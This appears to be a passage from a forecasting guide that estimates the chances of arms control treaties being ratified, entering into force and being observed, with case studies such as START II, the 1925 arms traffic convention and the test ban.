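If Democrats voted as they have for earlier Republican treaties, any treaty with the support of a third of Republicans would pass. A Democratic majority need not be an obstacle, since a Democratic Senate approved Nixon's arms treaty in 1972. But Democrats will control the Foreign Relations Committee and the Senate's schedule, so they could decline to bring a treaty to a vote. No Democratic Senate has voted on a major arms treaty from a Republican president since 1992, and Democrats might now be less willing to give a Republican president a success.

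A treaty that Democrats favour and most Republicans oppose would need at least 11 Republican votes. Each Democrat who defected would add one to that number, so five defections would raise it to 16, or 36% of the Republicans. Absences could lower it slightly. If three Republican opponents stayed away, as few as nine Republican votes would be enough. The Senate that a Democratic president would face in 2029 depends on the 2028 election, but at the present balance that president would need about as many Republican votes as Obama did in 2010.

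### From one rejection to a probability

Estimates of Senate approval for arms control treaties are better when they separate the chance that a treaty gets a vote from the chance that it wins one, and set a time limit for both. Woolf's figure of one rejection in about 20 agreements would suggest a 95% approval rate, but that rate does not count SALT II as a failure, and it treats the Threshold Test Ban Treaty as an ordinary approval despite its 14-year wait.

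On the list of 15 agreements, 12 had a vote within five years of signature, and 11 of those 12 passed. So

P(approved within five years | signed) = 12/15 × 11/12 = 0.80 × 0.92 = 0.73

or 73%. The exact 95% interval runs from 45% to 92%, and Laplace's rule gives 12 of 17, or 71%. Getting a vote was the bigger obstacle. A forecaster can then adjust the 0.80 for signs such as a hostile committee chairman or a president who has not submitted the treaty, and the 0.92 for a count of likely votes.

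A forecast based only on Senate votes can be misleading, as the test ban shows. By September 1999 the Senate had voted on 12 major arms agreements since 1963 (the 11 on the list and the Chemical Weapons Convention) and had approved all of them. Laplace's rule turns that record into a 93% chance of approval for the next one. A month later the Senate rejected the test ban, with 48 votes in favor.

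## Allowing for states that wait for each other

Senate approval covers only the United States. Other governments have their own ratification procedures, and some wait to see what the United States does before using them. A state ratifies conditionally when it makes its consent depend on another state's ratification or on the outcome of a different dispute. When several states do this, each can block the others, even if the entry-into-force clause doesn't require any particular state to ratify.

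A state can write its condition into the instrument it deposits or into the national law approving the treaty. It can also wait without writing the condition down, which is harder for a forecaster to spot.

### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose a treaty needs two states, and each has a 0.8 chance of ratifying. If they decide independently, the chance that both ratify is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Now suppose the second state always ratifies if the first does, and otherwise never does. Its own chance is still 0.8, but the chance that both ratify is now 0.8, the same as the first mover's. The general rule is

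P(both) = P(first ratifies) × P(second ratifies | first has)

so a forecaster needs the second state's chance given the first one's ratification, not its chance overall.

If each state will ratify only after the other has done so, the chance that both ratify is zero, however much they want the treaty. Real cases are usually less extreme. Suppose each state has a 0.3 chance of being willing to go first, independently of the other, and an unwilling state follows a first mover with a probability of 0.8. Both are willing to go first 9% of the time. Exactly one is willing 42% of the time, and the other follows in 0.42 × 0.8 = 34% of cases. The chance that both ratify is therefore about 43%. Most of the failures come from the 49% of cases in which neither state is willing to go first.

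Waiting also leaves less time for both states to ratify. If the first state has a 0.8 chance of ratifying within five years, spread evenly over that period, and the second needs two years to follow, only ratifications in the first three years leave enough time. The chance that both ratify within five years is then 0.48, compared with 0.80 if the second state followed immediately.

### The arms traffic convention of 1925

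The 1925 convention on the arms trade, signed in Geneva, would have placed international arms sales under supervision. It needed 14 ratifications and received 16, according to SIPRI, but never entered into force because many of those ratifications were conditional on other states ratifying too.

States were waiting for each other before the treaty was written. At the 1925 conference, Japan's delegate said his government had agreed to attend only if other named powers did too, according to a record in the Qatar Digital Library's *Arms Traffic Convention*. In 1926 Britain proposed that the arms-producing states all ratify at the same time. The foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, told parliament that Britain had put the proposal to 11 governments but had not yet received enough replies to judge the prospects, according to Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates.

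Britain later ratified on its own, but on condition that nine other countries did so: Austria, Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain, Sweden and the United States. Of these, only Spain, Sweden and the United States ever ratified, and Sweden's ratification was itself conditional. Under the convention's terms, any 14 states could bring it into force, but Britain's condition meant that any one of the nine could keep Britain out by not ratifying.

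Hansard (1931) lists the ratifications received by February 1931. The ratifications of Britain, Denmark, France and Sweden, and Australia's accession, would take effect only once certain other powers had ratified. Those of China, Egypt, Liberia, the Netherlands, Spain and Venezuela were unconditional, and Poland's excluded two articles. Four more states ratified later, bringing the total to 16. If the five conditions were never met, at most 11 of the 16 counted, three short of the 14 required.

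The convention would probably have cost arms exporters the most, because a government that restricted only its own arms makers risked losing sales to rivals. That may explain why Britain and France held back while Liberia and Venezuela did not. The official record of which ratifications were conditional was unreliable. An earlier answer in Hansard lists France's ratification as unconditional, but the 1931 answer contradicts this, and SIPRI marks the ratification as carrying a reservation or declaration. A forecaster should therefore read the deposited instruments rather than rely on a tally of ratifications.

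### START II and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

START II would have cut American and Russian long-range nuclear forces to 3,500 warheads each and banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. The two presidents signed it in January 1993, and the Senate approved it 87–4 in January 1996, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brief Chronology of START II* (2003). President Boris Yeltsin had sent it in June 1995 to the Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, which took almost five years to approve it.

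The Congressional Research Service's *START II Debate in the Russian Duma* explains that many deputies thought the treaty favoured the United States. The banned missiles were the core of Russia's nuclear forces. Most of the American ones carried three warheads, so the United States could keep them by removing two warheads from each. Most of the Russian ones carried ten, and the treaty allowed each side to remove no more than four per missile. Russia would have had to scrap them and build hundreds of single-warhead missiles that it could not afford.

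Supporters in Moscow replied that a further treaty, START III, could correct these problems. But the United States would not begin formal talks on START III until Russia ratified START II.

Other delays had little to do with warheads. In April 1998 Yeltsin forced the Duma to accept his choice of prime minister, and many deputies responded by refusing to deal with his other priorities. The Duma also put off votes after American air strikes on Iraq in December 1998 and on Yugoslavia in March 1999.

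To help the treaty win approval, the two governments signed a protocol in September 1997 that gave both sides five more years to make the cuts. They signed the agreements updating the ABM Treaty on missile defence the same day. The protocol changed a treaty the Senate had already approved, so the Senate had to vote again. President Bill Clinton said he would submit the protocol after the Russian parliament had approved START II.

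The Duma approved the treaty on 14 April 2000, by 288 votes to 131. Article 9 of the ratification law, printed in the Federation of American Scientists' *START II* (2000), barred Russia from exchanging instruments of ratification until the United States had ratified the protocol and the 1997 ABM agreements. Article 2 listed grounds for withdrawing from START II, including American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty and the stationing of nuclear weapons in new NATO states.

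Each government had now made its next step depend on the other's. Clinton had still not sent the 1997 agreements to the Senate, largely because Jesse Helms, chair of the Foreign Relations Committee, had indicated that his committee would reject the ABM ones (Bleek, 2000, *Russia Ratifies START II, Extension Protocol; ABM-Related Agreements Also Approved*). Helms thought the ABM Treaty wrongly held back American missile defence. The Senate might well have approved the protocol by itself, but Russia would not accept it without the ABM agreements. A forecaster who gave the Senate a 15% chance of approving the ABM agreements should have given START II at most a 15% chance of entering into force, even though both legislatures had approved the warhead cuts.

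The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty on 13 June 2002, and the next day Russia declared that START II no longer bound it. *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II* (Boese 2002) quotes an American official as saying that Russia's conditions had "made it impossible for START II to enter into force". Boese adds that many Russian politicians disliked the treaty but came to see it as leverage for preserving the ABM Treaty. In that case, the Duma approved START II partly because of the conditions, and a forecaster could not assume that an unconditional law would have passed.

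### The adapted conventional forces treaty

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe set equal limits on the tanks, artillery and aircraft of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved by the time the treaty entered into force, and NATO later began admitting the pact's former members. In November 1999, at a summit in Istanbul, the parties signed an adapted version with limits for each country. Russia also made a political commitment there to withdraw its remaining forces from Moldova and Georgia.

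Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine ratified the adaptation between 2000 and 2004. Graef's *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* recounts that NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia had kept its Istanbul commitments. The Dutch government's treaty database lists only three deposits under *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* because Ukraine never deposited its ratification.

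The Duma attached a statement to Russia's ratification. It said that, until the adaptation entered into force, Russia would honour the political commitments it had made in the negotiations, including military restraint in certain regions, provided that the other parties honoured theirs. The other parties' commitments included completing ratification quickly. NATO wanted Russia to withdraw its troops before NATO members ratified, while the Duma made Russian restraint depend on progress towards ratification.

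Russia did part of what NATO asked by reducing its munitions stocks in Moldova and signing a withdrawal agreement with Georgia in 2006. But the breakaway regions of both countries remained in dispute, so the issue was never fully settled. In June 2007 Russia demanded that the adaptation enter into force or at least apply temporarily. A month later President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would suspend the 1990 treaty. Efforts to bring the adaptation into force stopped after Russia's war with Georgia in 2008, and informal talks in 2010 and 2011 failed. In 2023 Russia left the 1990 treaty, citing NATO's failure to ratify the adaptation as one reason.

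Britain's condition in the 1925 convention was easy to check, because a country has either ratified or not. NATO's condition required a judgement about whether Russia had done enough, and it involved territorial conflicts that the treaty did not cover. A forecaster who gave every NATO parliament a 99% chance of approving the adaptation once Russia withdrew would still have had to estimate the chance of a settlement in Georgia and Moldova.

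### Who is waiting for whom in the test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty still lacks nine of its 44 required ratifications. Seven of the nine states have linked, or appear to have linked, their position to other states.

| State | What its position is linked to | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| China | Ratification by the United States | Observers' usual explanation |
| Russia | The American position | Revoked its ratification in 2023 |
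| India | A dated commitment by the nuclear powers to disarm | Its position in 1996 |
| Pakistan | Signature by India | Its position in 1996 |
| Egypt | Universal membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and disarmament | Its statement in 2025 |
| Israel | The regional situation and monitoring in the Middle East | Its statement in 2025 |
| Iran | Israel's nuclear weapons, though it stated no condition for ratifying | Its reply to Israel in 2025 |

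China has never ratified the test-ban treaty, so it has no formal condition on record. One reason to expect it to follow Washington is its interest in not being alone in giving up testing. Another is that the two countries ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention at the same time, though that is only one case, and both governments faced a deadline then.

Russia did not at first wait for the United States to ratify the test ban. The Duma approved the treaty in April 2000, six months after the Senate rejected it. The Jamestown Foundation thought this gave Russia "at least the moral high ground" at that month's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. PBS reported that Putin signed a bill revoking the ratification in 2023, which Russian leaders presented as matching the American position. A state can therefore make its commitment depend on another state's long after it ratifies. Because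 the test ban was not in force, the revocation counts as a failure of adoption rather than compliance.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States has a 10% chance of ratifying within ten years. If it ratifies, Russia and China each have an 80% chance of following, independently of each other; otherwise, neither ratifies. The chance that all three ratify is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 6.4%. Russia and China each have an 8% chance overall, so a forecaster who multiplied the three states' individual chances would get 0.1 × 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.064%, which is a hundred times too low.

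American ratification might not lead the others to join. Pakistan's 1996 condition for joining concerned India, while India's concerned disarmament by the nuclear powers. North Korea has refused talks on limiting its arsenal. According to Bjertén, the Arms Control Association told the 2025 conference on the treaty that China and Russia did not appear to have encouraged North Korea to join.

The Middle Eastern states are harder to model. At the same conference, Israel accused Iran of blocking inspections, and Iran replied that Israel's nearly 200 warheads were the greatest obstacle to a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. Egypt objected to treating all the required states as equally responsible for the delay. This is close to the case in which no state goes first, because none of the three offered to ratify if another did, so one ratification would not necessarily lead to the others.

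### Legislatures that rarely refuse

In Russia, both chambers of parliament must pass a law approving a treaty, and the president signs it. The Duma is the more powerful chamber. The upper house, the Federation Council, approved START II by 122 votes to 15, five days after the Duma did.

The Duma was an obstacle under Yeltsin because the Communist Party led a strong opposition there. After elections in late 1999 weakened the Communists, Putin won approval of START II within three weeks of being elected president. In 2023, the Duma voted unanimously to leave the conventional forces treaty, and Putin signed the law 19 days after his first order in the process. The change between 1999 and 2000 shows that a forecaster should check who controls the parliament before assuming it will follow the president.

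Under China's constitution, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the country's legislature, decides whether to ratify treaties, and the president carries out that decision. The committee is not known to have voted down an arms control treaty. The government submitted the test ban treaty around 2000 to the committee, which has never approved it.

China is a party to ten of the 15 universal arms treaties opened for signature since 1945, and never signed four of the others. The test ban is the only one that it has signed and not ratified. The main uncertainty is therefore whether China's leaders want a treaty:

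P(ratifies) = P(leaders want to ratify) × P(legislature approves | leaders want to ratify)

For China the last term may be as high as 0.98, but if there is only a 50% chance that the leaders want to ratify, the product is 0.49. A compliant legislature means that approval will probably be quick once the leaders decide, and that revocation can be just as quick, but it doesn't make ratification nearly certain.

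The Chinese leaders' decision may in turn depend on what the United States does. Based on the American record, there is a 73% chance that Congress approves a signed arms agreement within five years. If China had a 90% chance of following in time, the chance that both approve would be 0.73 × 0.90, or about 66%.

### When one capital approves

People often mistake one state's approval of a treaty for its entry into force. Headlines encourage this because "ratified" can describe a vote, a signature or the exchange of instruments. The Federation of American Scientists' *START II Treaty* (1996) includes the line "Ratified by the US Senate", although the Senate only consents to ratification. Bleek's headline in 2000 was that Russia had ratified START II, but his article warned that entry into force was unlikely soon. The Duma approved both START II and the test ban in April 2000, and neither has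 entered into force.

The mistake is easy to make because American approval predicted entry into force well for decades. By January 1996, Congress had approved ten earlier agreements on Kreps and colleagues' list, and all ten were in force. At the time of the 87–4 vote, a forecaster could reasonably have expected START II to enter into force too. That expectation was no longer reasonable in May 2000, because Russia's law had made START II depend on the Senate also approving the ABM agreements.

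## Deciding whether commitments without ratification count

SALT II, the 1979 treaty on American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, never entered into force, yet both governments stayed roughly within its limits for more than five years. It counts as a failure in a tally of treaties in force. A forecaster has to decide first whether to count such treaties as failures, because the choice can change the success rate by more than 25 percentage points.

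### Five routes around a two-thirds vote

An executive agreement binds the United States under international law just as a treaty does, but differs in who approves it at home. Other kinds of commitment create no legal obligation.

| Route | What it requires in the United States | Legally binding? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | The president's decision | Yes | Missile launch notification agreement, 1988 |
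| Executive agreement approved by Congress | A majority in both houses | Yes | SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 |
| Provisional application | Agreement among the signatories, and power under existing law to carry it out | Yes, until a state gives notice | European conventional forces treaty, July to November 1992 |
| Parallel unilateral statements | The president's decision | No | Withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 |
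| Politically binding text | The president's decision | No | Iran nuclear deal, 2015 |

*Alternative Approaches to Arms Control in a Changing World* (Kartchner and Pitman, 2002) lists what the State Department considers when it chooses between a treaty and an executive agreement, including whether the agreement commits the nation as a whole, whether it would affect domestic law, what Congress prefers and how long the agreement should last. An executive agreement binds later presidents, but one made on the president's authority alone can't override an earlier federal law. Congress can also authorise a type of agreement by statute and later revoke that authority, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023).

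Approval by both houses is only somewhat easier to get than a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Opponents in the Senate today can usually hold up a joint resolution unless 60 senators vote to end debate, so the threshold there falls from 67 votes to about 60. The president also needs a majority in the House of Representatives.

Ladha reports in *Whither the Treaty?* that more than 90% of the agreements the United States has concluded since 1939 are executive agreements, which do not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. That share is a poor guide to arms control, where only one of the 15 major agreements between Washington and Moscow (7%) was an executive agreement. The other executive agreements that Kartchner and Pitman mention dealt with matters such as crisis communication and launch notices, and did not cap forces.

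Non-binding agreements are harder to count because, until September 2023, the law required the government to report only binding agreements to Congress. Any growth rate for earlier years would be a guess. *An Empirical Look at U.S. Treaty Practice* (Buys, 2014) finds a fall in multilateral treaties since the 1990s, but it can't show whether other forms replaced them because its data leave out executive agreements.

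Non-binding texts can spread quickly. The United States released a political declaration on the military use of AI in February 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it by November 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. By comparison, the nuclear weapons ban took more than three years to collect 50 ratifications. But the current version of the declaration omits the first version's call for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

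### The law on arms limits made without a treaty

U.S. law restricts these routes for arms agreements. Section 2573 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code bars any action under an act of Congress that would "obligate the United States to reduce or limit the Armed Forces or armaments" in a militarily significant way, unless the action is taken under a treaty or authorized by further legislation. A president who wants a binding arms limit of this kind therefore needs the approval of either two thirds of the Senate or both houses of Congress.

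Kartchner and Pitman say Congress added this restriction in 1993. According to the U.S. Code, it comes from an act of 1961 and was amended in April 1994. The older wording covered any obligation to disarm, reduce or limit forces. The amendment added the words "in a militarily significant manner", which loosened the restriction slightly.

It is debatable whether the law covers politically binding texts, because it applies to action that would "obligate" the United States and such texts create no legal obligation. Kartchner and Pitman nevertheless think it severely limits a president's power to cut forces through informal agreements. In 1991, when the law was worded more broadly, President George H. W. Bush unilaterally announced large withdrawals of nuclear weapons without a vote in Congress. He could legally have reversed that decision.

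### SALT I and the vote in both houses

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT I Interim Agreement on 26 May 1972. It froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The Soviet Union had 1,618 land-based launchers to the United States' 1,054, and it could also have more on submarines, 950 to 710.

Ladha, citing an earlier article by Benjamin Loeb, says the administration chose an executive agreement because it doubted that two thirds of the Senate would approve a treaty. Senator Henry Jackson, who objected to the unequal numbers, led the opposition.

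The House passed the resolution of approval in August. The vote is usually given as 329–7, but the congressional vote database Voteview lists it as 330–7 (*92nd Congress > House > Vote 566*). In September the Senate voted 56–35 to adopt an amendment from Jackson that required future agreements to set equal limits for the two countries (Voteview). The Senate then approved the resolution 88–2, and the House accepted the amended version 308–4 (Voteview). Nixon signed it on 30 September, and the agreement took effect on 3 October, according to the text of the *Interim Agreement* (1972).

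The fear of losing looks exaggerated in hindsight, because an 88–2 vote would have been more than enough for a treaty. But the administration could not have known the margin in May, and the vote came after Jackson had won his amendment.

Getting approval from both houses of Congress wasn't faster than getting it from the Senate alone. The Interim Agreement and the ABM Treaty on missile defence were signed on the same day. The Senate approved the treaty on 3 August, but Congress took eight more weeks to approve the Interim Agreement because both houses had to pass the resolution in the same words. The two agreements took effect together, 130 days after signature. Until then, according to the State Department, each side understood that the other would do nothing the agreements prohibited unless it gave notice that it was abandoning them.

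The Interim Agreement was due to expire in October 1977, before the negotiators had finished SALT II. Both governments said they would keep observing its limits, this time without a vote in Congress, so the binding agreement became a political commitment.

### Limits that held without ratification

After Carter withdrew SALT II from the Senate, President Reagan opposed the treaty but pledged not to undercut its central limits. Woolf dates the end of that policy to 1985, when the treaty would have expired. The United States first exceeded one of the limits in November 1986, so the restraint lasted more than five years by either date.

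The United States and the Soviet Union refrained from building far beyond SALT II's limits, but they did not carry out the treaty in full. It would have capped each side at 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 at the start of 1981. The Soviet Union had about 2,500 when it signed and never made the required reductions. Reagan's administration also accused it of breaking other provisions, including one on encrypting data from missile tests.

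The Threshold Test Ban Treaty's limit of 150 kilotons was due to start on 31 March 1976. Both governments pledged to observe it while the treaty awaited ratification, and they probably did so for 14 years. We cannot be certain, because the Reagan administration thought several Soviet tests had likely exceeded the limit. The inspections that could have settled the matter came only with the new verification protocols, so the evidence of compliance was weakest in the years before ratification.

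In both cases the limits required little sacrifice. Critics of SALT II complained that its ceilings roughly matched the forces the two countries already had. By contrast, START II would have required Russia to give up its core missiles, and Russia kept them.

The withdrawals of 1991 are the best evidence that states sometimes accept large cuts informally. On 27 September Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, responded with similar measures a week later. Estimates that Ladha collects suggest that the American stock fell from between 5,000 and 7,000 in 1991 to below 2,000 in 2001, and the Russian stock from between 12,000 and 22,000 to below 4,000. Both governments keep these figures largely secret and agreed on no inspections, so the estimates are rough. The Soviet Union was also collapsing, which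 gave Moscow its own reasons to bring scattered weapons under control.

### The test ban in operation

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has an organisation, a budget and a working monitoring system, although it is not in force. The signatories set up a Preparatory Commission in November 1996. At the end of 2025, 293 of the 321 planned monitoring stations (91%) were certified, according to the CTBTO. States that have not ratified also take part. For example, a Chinese station that detects very low-frequency sound was certified in 2025.

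This monitoring is less secure than it would be under a treaty in force. Of the 89 countries that host monitoring facilities, 50 have signed an agreement with the commission on how to run them, and 42 of those agreements are in force. The commission sends data to the signatories, which must interpret it themselves.

The ban on testing rests mainly on national moratoria. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, and the United States stopped in 1992 under a temporary law. Both stopped before the treaty opened for signature in 1996, so signing it can't explain why they stopped, though it may help explain why they didn't start again. India and Pakistan, which had not signed, tested in 1998, and North Korea has tested since 2006.

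On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear weapons testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Vladimir Putin then asked Russian officials for proposals on preparing for tests. A moratorium that depends on what others do is vulnerable to accusations of testing, such as Washington's against China in February 2026, as well as to tests. States at the 2025 conference on the treaty had called for moratoria to continue, but warned that they lack the treaty's "permanent and legally binding effect".

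### The Iran deal

On 14 July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran accepted extensive monitoring and limits on its nuclear programme, and the other governments lifted sanctions. President Barack Obama treated the deal as a political commitment and did not submit it to the Senate as a treaty.

Congress had passed a law that gave it time to review the Iran nuclear deal and vote to block it. In September 2015, 58 senators voted to end debate on a resolution of disapproval, two short of the 60 they needed. The deal therefore survived with the support of only 42 senators, whereas a treaty would have needed 67.

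The same lack of support made the deal easy to leave. Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, less than three years after the agreement, without a vote or a notice period, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019, and in June 2025 the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

For a forecast made in 2015, the agreement would count as a success if the question was whether the negotiators would reach it and put it into effect, but as a failure if the question was whether its limits would hold for five years.

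### Speed against staying power

In 2002, when START II and the test ban were both stalled, Kartchner and Pitman explained why officials were losing patience with treaties. Informal agreements can take effect quickly and suit periods when relations are too poor for long negotiations. They can also work between unequal forces, since nobody has to draft limits that look identical on both sides. Governments can still adjust if circumstances change.

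That freedom is also the main objection to informal commitments. Either government can easily drop one, so neither can plan around it with much confidence. Informal commitments also usually lack the detailed definitions and inspections that make cheating visible. Some governments will refuse to make serious concessions without a binding text. Kartchner and Pitman predicted that Russia would be one of them, and a few months later Russia insisted on a binding text for the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty.

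Ratification offers less protection than this contrast suggests. The first Trump administration left at least 12 major international agreements, five of them ratified treaties, according to *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023). A forecaster can't tell which kind is less likely to be abandoned without knowing how many agreements of each kind were open to withdrawal. The treaties did require notice, however. The United States announced its withdrawal from the INF Treaty on missiles six months before leaving, which gave other governments time to respond but did not save the treaty.

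A treaty can also be legally in force but work much like an informal pledge, as New START did for its last three years. When Russia suspended its participation in 2023, it stopped inspections and data exchanges but promised to keep to the treaty's numerical limits.

### Recounting the 15 agreements

The effect on the base rate is clearest in the list of 15 major agreements between Washington and Moscow. Ten of them (67%) entered into force within five years of signature. Success could instead mean that both governments observed the limits for at least five years from the date they were due to start.

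Compliance can be judged loosely, by whether both sides broadly kept to the agreement, or strictly, by whether they met all its main numerical limits. The strict test changes the result for two agreements. The Soviet Union never made SALT II's cut to 2,250, and Russia missed the 1995 deadline for the regional limits in the European conventional forces treaty. The parties then relaxed those limits.

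| Agreement | In force within five years | Observed, loose test | Observed, strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | No | Yes | Yes |
| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty | No | Yes | Yes |
| SALT II | No | Yes | No |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | Yes | Yes | No |
| START II | No | No | No |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | No | Yes | Yes |
| The other nine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
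| **Total** | **10 of 15 (67%)** | **14 of 15 (93%)** | **12 of 15 (80%)** |

Four failures count as successes under the loose test, and START II is the only agreement that fails every test. Several entries are judgement calls. The two 1970s test treaties pass the strict test only if Soviet explosions stayed below 150 kilotons. The comprehensive test ban passes because the table covers only the United States and Russia, and it would fail if success required all 44 states on the treaty's list not to test.

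Counting observed agreements as successes also credits them with restraint that might have happened anyway. Five agreements were not in force after five years. The two governments observed four of them, but those four mostly limited the governments to what they were already doing. If a proposed treaty would require a state to give up something valuable, START II is the closer comparison, and the 93% rate is far too high.

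### Keeping one definition throughout

The right definition depends on what the forecast is for. A forecaster interested in legal duties, inspections or what happens after a change of government should count treaties in force, while one interested in whether states restrain themselves for a few years can count observance. The usual mistake is to switch definitions partway through. Someone might start with a 30% chance that states sign a binding treaty, find that only 67% of comparable treaties took effect within five years, and then decide to count observance, which raises that share to 93%. The estimated chance of adoption then rises from 0.30 × 0.67 = 20% to 0.30 × 0.93 = 28% only because the definition changed.

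The formula for expected risk reduction multiplies adoption by compliance. Using the new figure for adoption with the full compliance figure would also count the same risk of cheating twice, because an agreement that both sides observed for five years has already shown some compliance.

The 93% also doesn't apply to political declarations, because all 15 agreements were texts that governments signed intending them to be binding. If a declaration would count as success, the forecaster should raise the chance of reaching an agreement, since declarations are easier to sign, but needs separate evidence on how long they last. The examples here are the Iran deal, which the United States left within three years, and the 1991 withdrawals, which seem to have continued for a decade, but two well-known cases are not enough to establish a base rate.

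A forecaster who cares about both outcomes can use the record to help estimate the adoption formula's extra term for treaties signed but not in force. With a 30% chance of signature and a 67% chance of entry into force within five years, there is a 20% chance of a treaty in force and a 10% chance of one that is signed but pending. The two governments observed four of the five pending agreements on the list, so Laplace's rule gives a 5/7, or 71%, chance that states would observe a pending treaty. Multiplying this by the 10% gives about a 7% chance of a treaty that states observe but don't bring into force.

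The two outcomes can then have different values. Suppose, with the same invented figures as before, that a treaty in force has a 0.7 chance of compliance and removes 0.4 of the risk if states comply. Suppose that an observed but unratified treaty removes only 0.2, because it comes without inspections. The expected risk reduction is

0.20 × 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.07 × 0.2 = 0.056 + 0.014 = 0.07

or 7%, of which the unratified treaty contributes a fifth.

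## Adding the step before signature: agreements that were never concluded

The 20% estimate of adoption comes from multiplying a 67% rate taken from real agreements by an invented 30% chance of signature. Lists of signed treaties can't provide a real figure to replace the invented one, because they leave out every proposal that governments rejected, abandoned or never discussed.

### How missing proposals raise the rate

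Governments tend to sign treaties they expect to ratify. Negotiators drop terms that a legislature would refuse, and a government that dislikes a draft can walk away before signing. Many of the weakest proposals therefore never reach signature, which partly explains why signed treaties so often enter into force.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments make 40 serious proposals for security treaties, sign 15 of them and bring 12 into force. The success rate is 80% (12 of 15) counted from signature but 30% (12 of 40) counted from proposal.

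The 80% figure can mislead even a forecaster who allows for the chance of signature. Suppose 15 of the 40 proposals required little of anyone, and the other 25 required rivals to give up something they valued.

| Proposals (invented) | Made | Signed | In force | Share of signed in force | Share of proposed in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undemanding | 15 | 12 | 11 | 92% | 73% |
| Demanding | 25 | 3 | 1 | 33% | 4% |
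| All | 40 | 15 | 12 | 80% | 30% |

A forecaster who correctly gives a demanding proposal a 12% chance of signature, then multiplies by the general 80% rate of entry into force, gets about 10%, when the true figure is 4%. The gap might be smaller in practice, since a demanding treaty that survives hard bargaining may have unusually strong support.

The chance of signature also has two parts, because a proposal can fail before anyone negotiates it:

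P(signed) = P(talks begin) × P(signed | talks begin)

### Four proposals that produced no treaty

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every potentially dangerous atomic activity and inspect the rest. The United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, would dispose of its bombs once the controls were working. No Security Council member would be able to veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban and destroy the weapons first. The commission approved the American plan that December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet participation. Under Baruch's sequence, the Soviet Union, which did not test a bomb until August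 1949, would have opened its territory to inspection while the United States still had the only bombs.

States have never negotiated a draft of the fissile material cut-off treaty, which would ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. President Clinton proposed it in September 1993, and the UN General Assembly endorsed the idea by consensus that December. In 1995 the Conference on Disarmament, which also decides by consensus, agreed on a mandate that left open whether the treaty would cover existing stocks. A committee met for a few weeks in 1998. In 2009 the conference adopted a programme of work that included the treaty. Pakistan then objected that a ban on new production alone would lock in India's larger stock, and under the consensus rule its objection was enough to stop the talks from starting.

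The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections. In 1994 its parties set up a group to draft a protocol that would add some form of verification, and by the spring of 2001 the group's chairman had produced a compromise text with compulsory declarations, visits to facilities and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected it on 25 July 2001. Its delegate said the protocol would not improve confidence in compliance and would put national security and commercial secrets at risk. The change of president may also have mattered, since the Bush administration, according to the Congressional Research Service, usually preferred unilateral or ad hoc measures to formal treaties. The other governments did not go ahead without Washington. In a tally of signed treaties, the convention counts as a success and the six years of talks on the protocol don't appear.

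The longest of the four failures was the Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions talks, in which NATO and the Warsaw Pact discussed cutting their troops in Central Europe. The two sides met in Vienna from October 1973 to February 1989 without signing an agreement. They could not agree on how many soldiers the Warsaw Pact already had, with the Western estimate well over 100,000 higher than the Eastern one. *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control* (Nelson 2013), a dissertation on why arms negotiations succeed or fail, puts more weight on motive. It finds that senior leaders took little interest, that neither side felt threatened enough, and that none of the proposals would have done much to reduce the risk of surprise attack, which the talks were meant to address.

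Talks on the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe opened a month after the Vienna talks closed, and the parties signed the treaty 20 months later. Mikhail Gorbachev had already announced large Soviet cuts in December 1988, and the new talks dealt with weapons, which are easier to count than soldiers.

American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty even faster, in ten days in July 1963. They had been discussing a ban on all nuclear tests since 1958, but could not settle how many inspections a year would be enough to check for underground explosions. The 1963 treaty banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect for itself. Measured from 1958, however, the negotiation took nearly five years, so a forecaster estimating how long talks last has to decide when they began.

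### When inspections reveal too much

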